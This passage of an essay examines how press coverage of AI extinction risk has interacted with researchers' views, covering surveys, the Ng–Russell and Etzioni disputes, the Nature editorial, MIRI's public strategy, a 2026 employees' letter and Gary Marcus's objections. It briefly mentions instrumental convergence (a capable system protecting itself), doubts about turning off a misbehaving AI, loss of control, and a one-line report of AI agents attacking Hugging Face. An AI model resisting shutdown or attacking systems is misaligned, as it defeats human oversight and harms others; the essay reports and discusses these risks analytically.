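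Respondents to the next survey, in December 2024, could have read those headlines. They might have learned that more of their colleagues were worried than they had thought, and felt freer to give a high number. They might also have taken 5 per cent as the normal answer and stayed close to it.

The 2024 survey answers came out during the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation, and Portfolio used them to argue that more than a media panic was behind the recent news. Portfolio is right about the timing, because the researchers had answered 21 months before Coxon resigned. But by December 2024 the press had been publishing warnings from Hawking, Musk and others for a decade, so the survey cannot show that researchers formed their views without the influence of press coverage.

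### Concern about the risk and work on it

Researchers can think AI might destroy humanity without acting on that belief. In 2024, 72 per cent of researchers surveyed wanted more or much more research on AI safety, but someone who works on translation software can want the field to do more of it without changing her own plans.

Extinction also ranks fairly low among researchers' concerns. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of those surveyed saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77 per cent in the manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent in a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also described by Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

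Similarly, many American voters who expect extinction rank other issues higher. How researchers rank their concerns may affect what they work on more than how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance but worries most about deepfakes will probably work on detecting deepfakes, if she changes direction at all.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop given the risk. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. The share who chose a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

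### Low concern and low familiarity

Perhaps researchers ignore the danger because they have never come across the argument for it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself. Yudkowsky's Riemann hypothesis example illustrates this idea.

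Of the experts, 63 per cent had either never heard the term or knew only the name. According to the paper's summary, just 21 per cent had heard of it, but the results show that 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well. By contrast, all the experts knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms.

Experts who were less familiar with AI safety research were also less worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the safety research than from disagreeing with it.

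The relationship is fairly weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. And about one respondent in eleven worked in AI safety. These respondents would be both familiar and concerned, which could produce some of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

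Field suggests that public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *Terminator*, while few people discuss the technical arguments. When he asked for the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert mentioned the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Someone who thinks safety researchers believe this has a good reason to ignore them. Poor coverage could therefore keep researchers out of AI safety, but Field did not ask his respondents what they had read in the press.

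His survey also included a small experiment, in which each expert read either one of three warnings or a neutral article from *Wired*. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. The experts found a warning by Russell the most convincing.

Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it would miss all but large effects. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that one short warning, which is often all a newspaper article gives, transforms a typical expert's views.

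### Counting papers on AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 AI safety papers published from 2017 to 2022. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that time, though safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

That growth came before the warnings of 2023, so they cannot have caused it. The coverage of 2014 and 2015, Musk's grants, and Open Philanthropy's later, larger grants could all have contributed. Companies also had commercial reasons to pay for some of the work, because methods that make a chatbot follow instructions count as safety research and make it a better product.

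The count also covers much more than extinction risk, including work on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, on bias, and on explaining a program's decisions. It would include a paper on why a self-driving car misreads a dirty road sign, even if its author has never thought about superintelligence.

Following individual researchers would reveal more than counting papers. Someone could examine the earlier work of everyone who published a first safety paper in 2016 and compare them with researchers who had similar records but did not move into safety. If those who moved had received grants or worked with safety researchers beforehand, money and contacts would look more important than the press. A computer scientist who called her subject "robustness" in 2013 and "AI safety" in 2016, while using the same methods on the same problems, would still look like a newcomer to the field.

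## How AI researchers have responded to the coverage

Many AI researchers have commented on the press coverage, but few have said it changed what they work on. Some complained that reporters frightened people about a distant danger. Others considered the danger real but complained that reporters misrepresented it. Since 2023, some researchers who are worried about AI have also sought press coverage themselves.

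In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, Rahtz (2017), a newcomer to the field, recalls starting out "unequivocally excited" and then growing uneasy as the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media "gradually seeped into" him. This comes close to describing an effect of press coverage, but the press is only one of the three influences he names, and he describes feeling hesitant, not changing his research topic.

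### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015, a reporter asked Andrew Ng about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no path from existing software to software that would "turn evil". He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, which was that either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not yet know how to do anything productive about it.

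A year later Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted Ng giving a shorter version of the comparison: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This version leaves out his point about productive work, which was his best argument because someone can believe in a danger and still have no useful way to reduce it. Ng also said he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to join one. He expected AI to take people's jobs much sooner.

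In 2019, Stuart Russell responded to Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also thought the comparison misleading because companies are spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He preferred to compare AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

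Russell responds well to the claim that the danger is too distant. He is less convincing on whether early work would have been useful, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, while in 2015 nobody knew what an advanced AI would look like. Ng's "hundreds of years" now looks too long. By the end of 2024, the typical AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042.

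### A survey that did not ask about danger

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed 193 fellows of the AAAI, a professional body for AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would be achieved. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

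That September, Etzioni reported the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the 54 as unworried.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked his survey respondents about a threat. They said that Russell was one of the respondents who chose "more than 25 years". They also wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change that are more than 25 years away.

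Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500, and that answer doesn't show whether either of them feared it. Only the 20 fellows who chose "never" gave an answer implying that they saw no danger from superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. That would also have overstated the result, because expecting something is not the same as thinking it inevitable.

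Their own evidence was better but not perfect. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" referred to an existential catastrophe, so this majority could have included researchers who feared nothing worse than mass unemployment. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute, FHI, according to the institute itself, but the note about him under the reply listed only his post at Yale.

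Etzioni responded on 2 November, apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreeing that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Etzioni told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He later published a list of warning signs that advanced AI was near. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises the list, which includes AI doctors and fully self-driving cars. The list was more useful than the survey because it described the evidence that should change readers' minds.

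Each camp also tried to explain away the other's views. Etzioni compared Musk and Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell suspected that colleagues who denied the risk were uniting to defend AI against what they saw as attacks. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) likens scepticism about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. These explanations may be right about people's motives, but they are useful only after someone has shown that the other side is wrong.

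### Robots, skulls and evil machines

Dafoe and Russell complained that the media present the danger as a machine that spontaneously becomes conscious and malevolent. Much like Yudkowsky, they thought the danger came instead from the objectives people give to a system more intelligent than themselves. Researchers could argue against the film version too, as Ng did when he talked about evil and sentience.

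Pictures make this misunderstanding worse. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, illustrated Russell's 2019 article with a robot hand holding a human skull, but an AI could pose the danger he describes without hating people or having hands. Readers who saw only the picture would have got the idea he was trying to correct.

Since 2021 the Better Images of AI project has offered editors free alternatives to the usual pictures of humanoid robots and glowing brains. But a badly specified objective is hard to illustrate, and readers would learn little about why people were worried from an accurate picture of a data centre.

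Some researchers thought the headlines repeated old claims. Responding to Hawking's warning, the computer scientist Mark Bishop noted that Kevin Warwick had made a very similar prediction in a 1997 book. Bishop accepted that Hawking's version had warranted headlines that week.

### From friendly AI to alignment

The vocabulary AI researchers use has changed since Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly AI" in 2001, mostly between 2014 and 2016. Russell began to speak of aligning AI with human values in 2014, and at the end of that year Yudkowsky's institute published a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 asked for "robust and beneficial" AI. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others, discussed everyday accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.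 In September 2026 Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence".

Ridicule from journalists may have driven "friendly AI" out of use, but this is conjecture, since neither the 2014 agenda nor the 2016 paper gives ridicule as a reason for its wording. The word "friendly" was easy to mistake for "good-natured", and Lev Grossman had followed it with a joke in *Time* in 2011.

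Other explanations for the newer terms are at least as good. Researchers from ordinary machine learning entered the field and brought their own vocabulary, and the first large grants arrived in the same years. The newer terms also suit more kinds of work, since an engineer can make a current chatbot slightly safer or better aligned and publish the result.

### The Nature editorial

In June 2023, after that spring's warnings, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and asked that Britain's forthcoming AI summit include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities most at risk.

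Several academics had already made similar complaints. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* called superintelligence even more speculative than general AI, and said people could understand it no better than an ant can understand people. This comparison gives a reason to distrust detailed predictions about superintelligence, but little reassurance about what such a system might do.

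The most careful reply to *Nature* came from a philosopher and a historian, Price and Connelly (2023). In *Nature and the Machines*, they argue that people can worry about present harms and extinction at once, and that only someone who follows the latest systems can see some near-term dangers, such as terrorists using a chatbot to develop weapons. Later experiments support the first point, at least for readers, whose concern about present harms did not consistently fall after they read about extinction.

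Their main argument is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They use commercial aviation as a rough standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. If AI had a one in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is at least a million times that one in 10 million limit.

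Price and Connelly claim that the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger, though they do not claim that it is real. The weakness of their rule is that anyone can demand attention by imagining a large enough disaster. They guard against this by telling institutions to listen to experts, which helps less when the experts disagree. They also had a stake in the subject, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director.

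*Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also complained that the editorial dismissed the concerns "without engagement". *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August by AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023), argued for discussing both kinds of risk.

### MIRI goes to the public

For most of its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, concentrated on technical research. In 2023 it shifted to addressing the general public, through his essay in *Time*, a TED talk and podcast appearances. MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

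On 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy, which aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Policymakers were the main audience, but MIRI also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians try to please voters. It did not expect to persuade a supermajority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to.

The strategy distinguishes "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years, from "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, which follows the news. For example, someone who hears Yudkowsky on a talk show might look up the institute's website, read a book and subscribe to a newsletter, which keeps the subject in mind until the next talk show. The planned rock content included a short book for general readers, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared the following year.

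People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. MIRI replied that many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public. It chose to be blunt, accepting that it might be "discounted or uninvited" for a while. It also admitted that it could hardly measure which channels worked.

Howe reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that in 2023 the media asked for more interviews, especially with Yudkowsky, than MIRI could supply. Demand fell in 2024, just as MIRI was hiring writers and running a press office.

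### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it within days, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

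*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet.

The open letter's restraint made it easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises the choice of "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and notes that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. This is a supporter's reading rather than the organisers' account, but the signatories' comments fit it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google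 thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

The coverage lost some of this care. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. They had asked for a way to slow it, which does not imply that a slowdown is needed now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

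### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks the alarm has backfired. He already doubted the extinction threat in 2023, though he urged caution about AI (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), written two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Marcus said that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He argued that investors put in billions more whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone, and that the resulting concentration of power is itself dangerous.

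He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and valued his testimony about what people inside the companies believe. But he thought those people knew little about the world beyond their technical work. He also said he had never seen any of them explain convincingly how a superintelligence with a motive to take over would kill everyone. Geoffrey Irving attempted such an explanation a few weeks later in a *Time* essay that listed four necessary skills.

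Marcus offers no investment figures to support his claim about investors. There is better evidence that fear of AI helped to create two of the companies now racing to build it. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what others would do with advanced AI, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. This would support Marcus's complaint about the ideas, but it does not show that press coverage of them had this effect.

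Marcus has also contributed to the alarm. He lists the 2023 letter calling for a pause among the doomers' publicity successes, although he signed it. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he called for more than the companies' own rules, and Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports his warning that AI will kill people. His position is consistent, since AI could kill people without causing extinction, but an editor looking for a frightening headline could quote him as easily as Coxon.

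### What medialization would predict

If scientists adapt to the demands of the news media, we would expect them to sharpen their claims to suit headlines. Sceptics did this as well as people who were worried about AI. Ng's joke became more quotable as he repeated it, and Etzioni got a bold headline from a survey about dates. Marcus's title was also blunter than his first reaction to Coxon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes that reaction, in which he called Coxon's account exaggerated but "disconcerting (and plausible)".

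Other evidence suggests that researchers understate their worries, the opposite of what Weingart called the Cassandra syndrome. *Pacing the Frontier* could have been more dramatic, but it would probably have had fewer signatures. MIRI and Coxon both say that worried insiders tone down their views in public. Both want people to be more alarmed, so they have a reason to believe this, but Hubinger confirmed it for his own company.

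Medialization might also hurt moderates, because reporters prefer strong opinions and colleagues come to see caution as weakness. Most of the recorded harm, however, was to people who were alarmed. An anonymous fellow insulted Bostrom, and strangers attacked Coxon's character. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a communications gaffe or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Moderates may still have lost airtime, which would be harder to document than an insult.

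Paul Christiano's case fits that possibility. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and thought people could make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) featured him near the top. The headline refers to extinction, but he had said that most people could die. His warning was news partly because his position had changed, so his case does not show that reporters had ignored him as a moderate.

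The deepest form of medialization would change the science itself. MIRI comes closest to this, because it put communication and policy ahead of the technical research it had done for years. But it said it did so because it was pessimistic about that research, and it kept its message blunt even though it expected to lose invitations as a result. It was using the press to reach governments, and there is little sign that the demands of the press changed what it believed.
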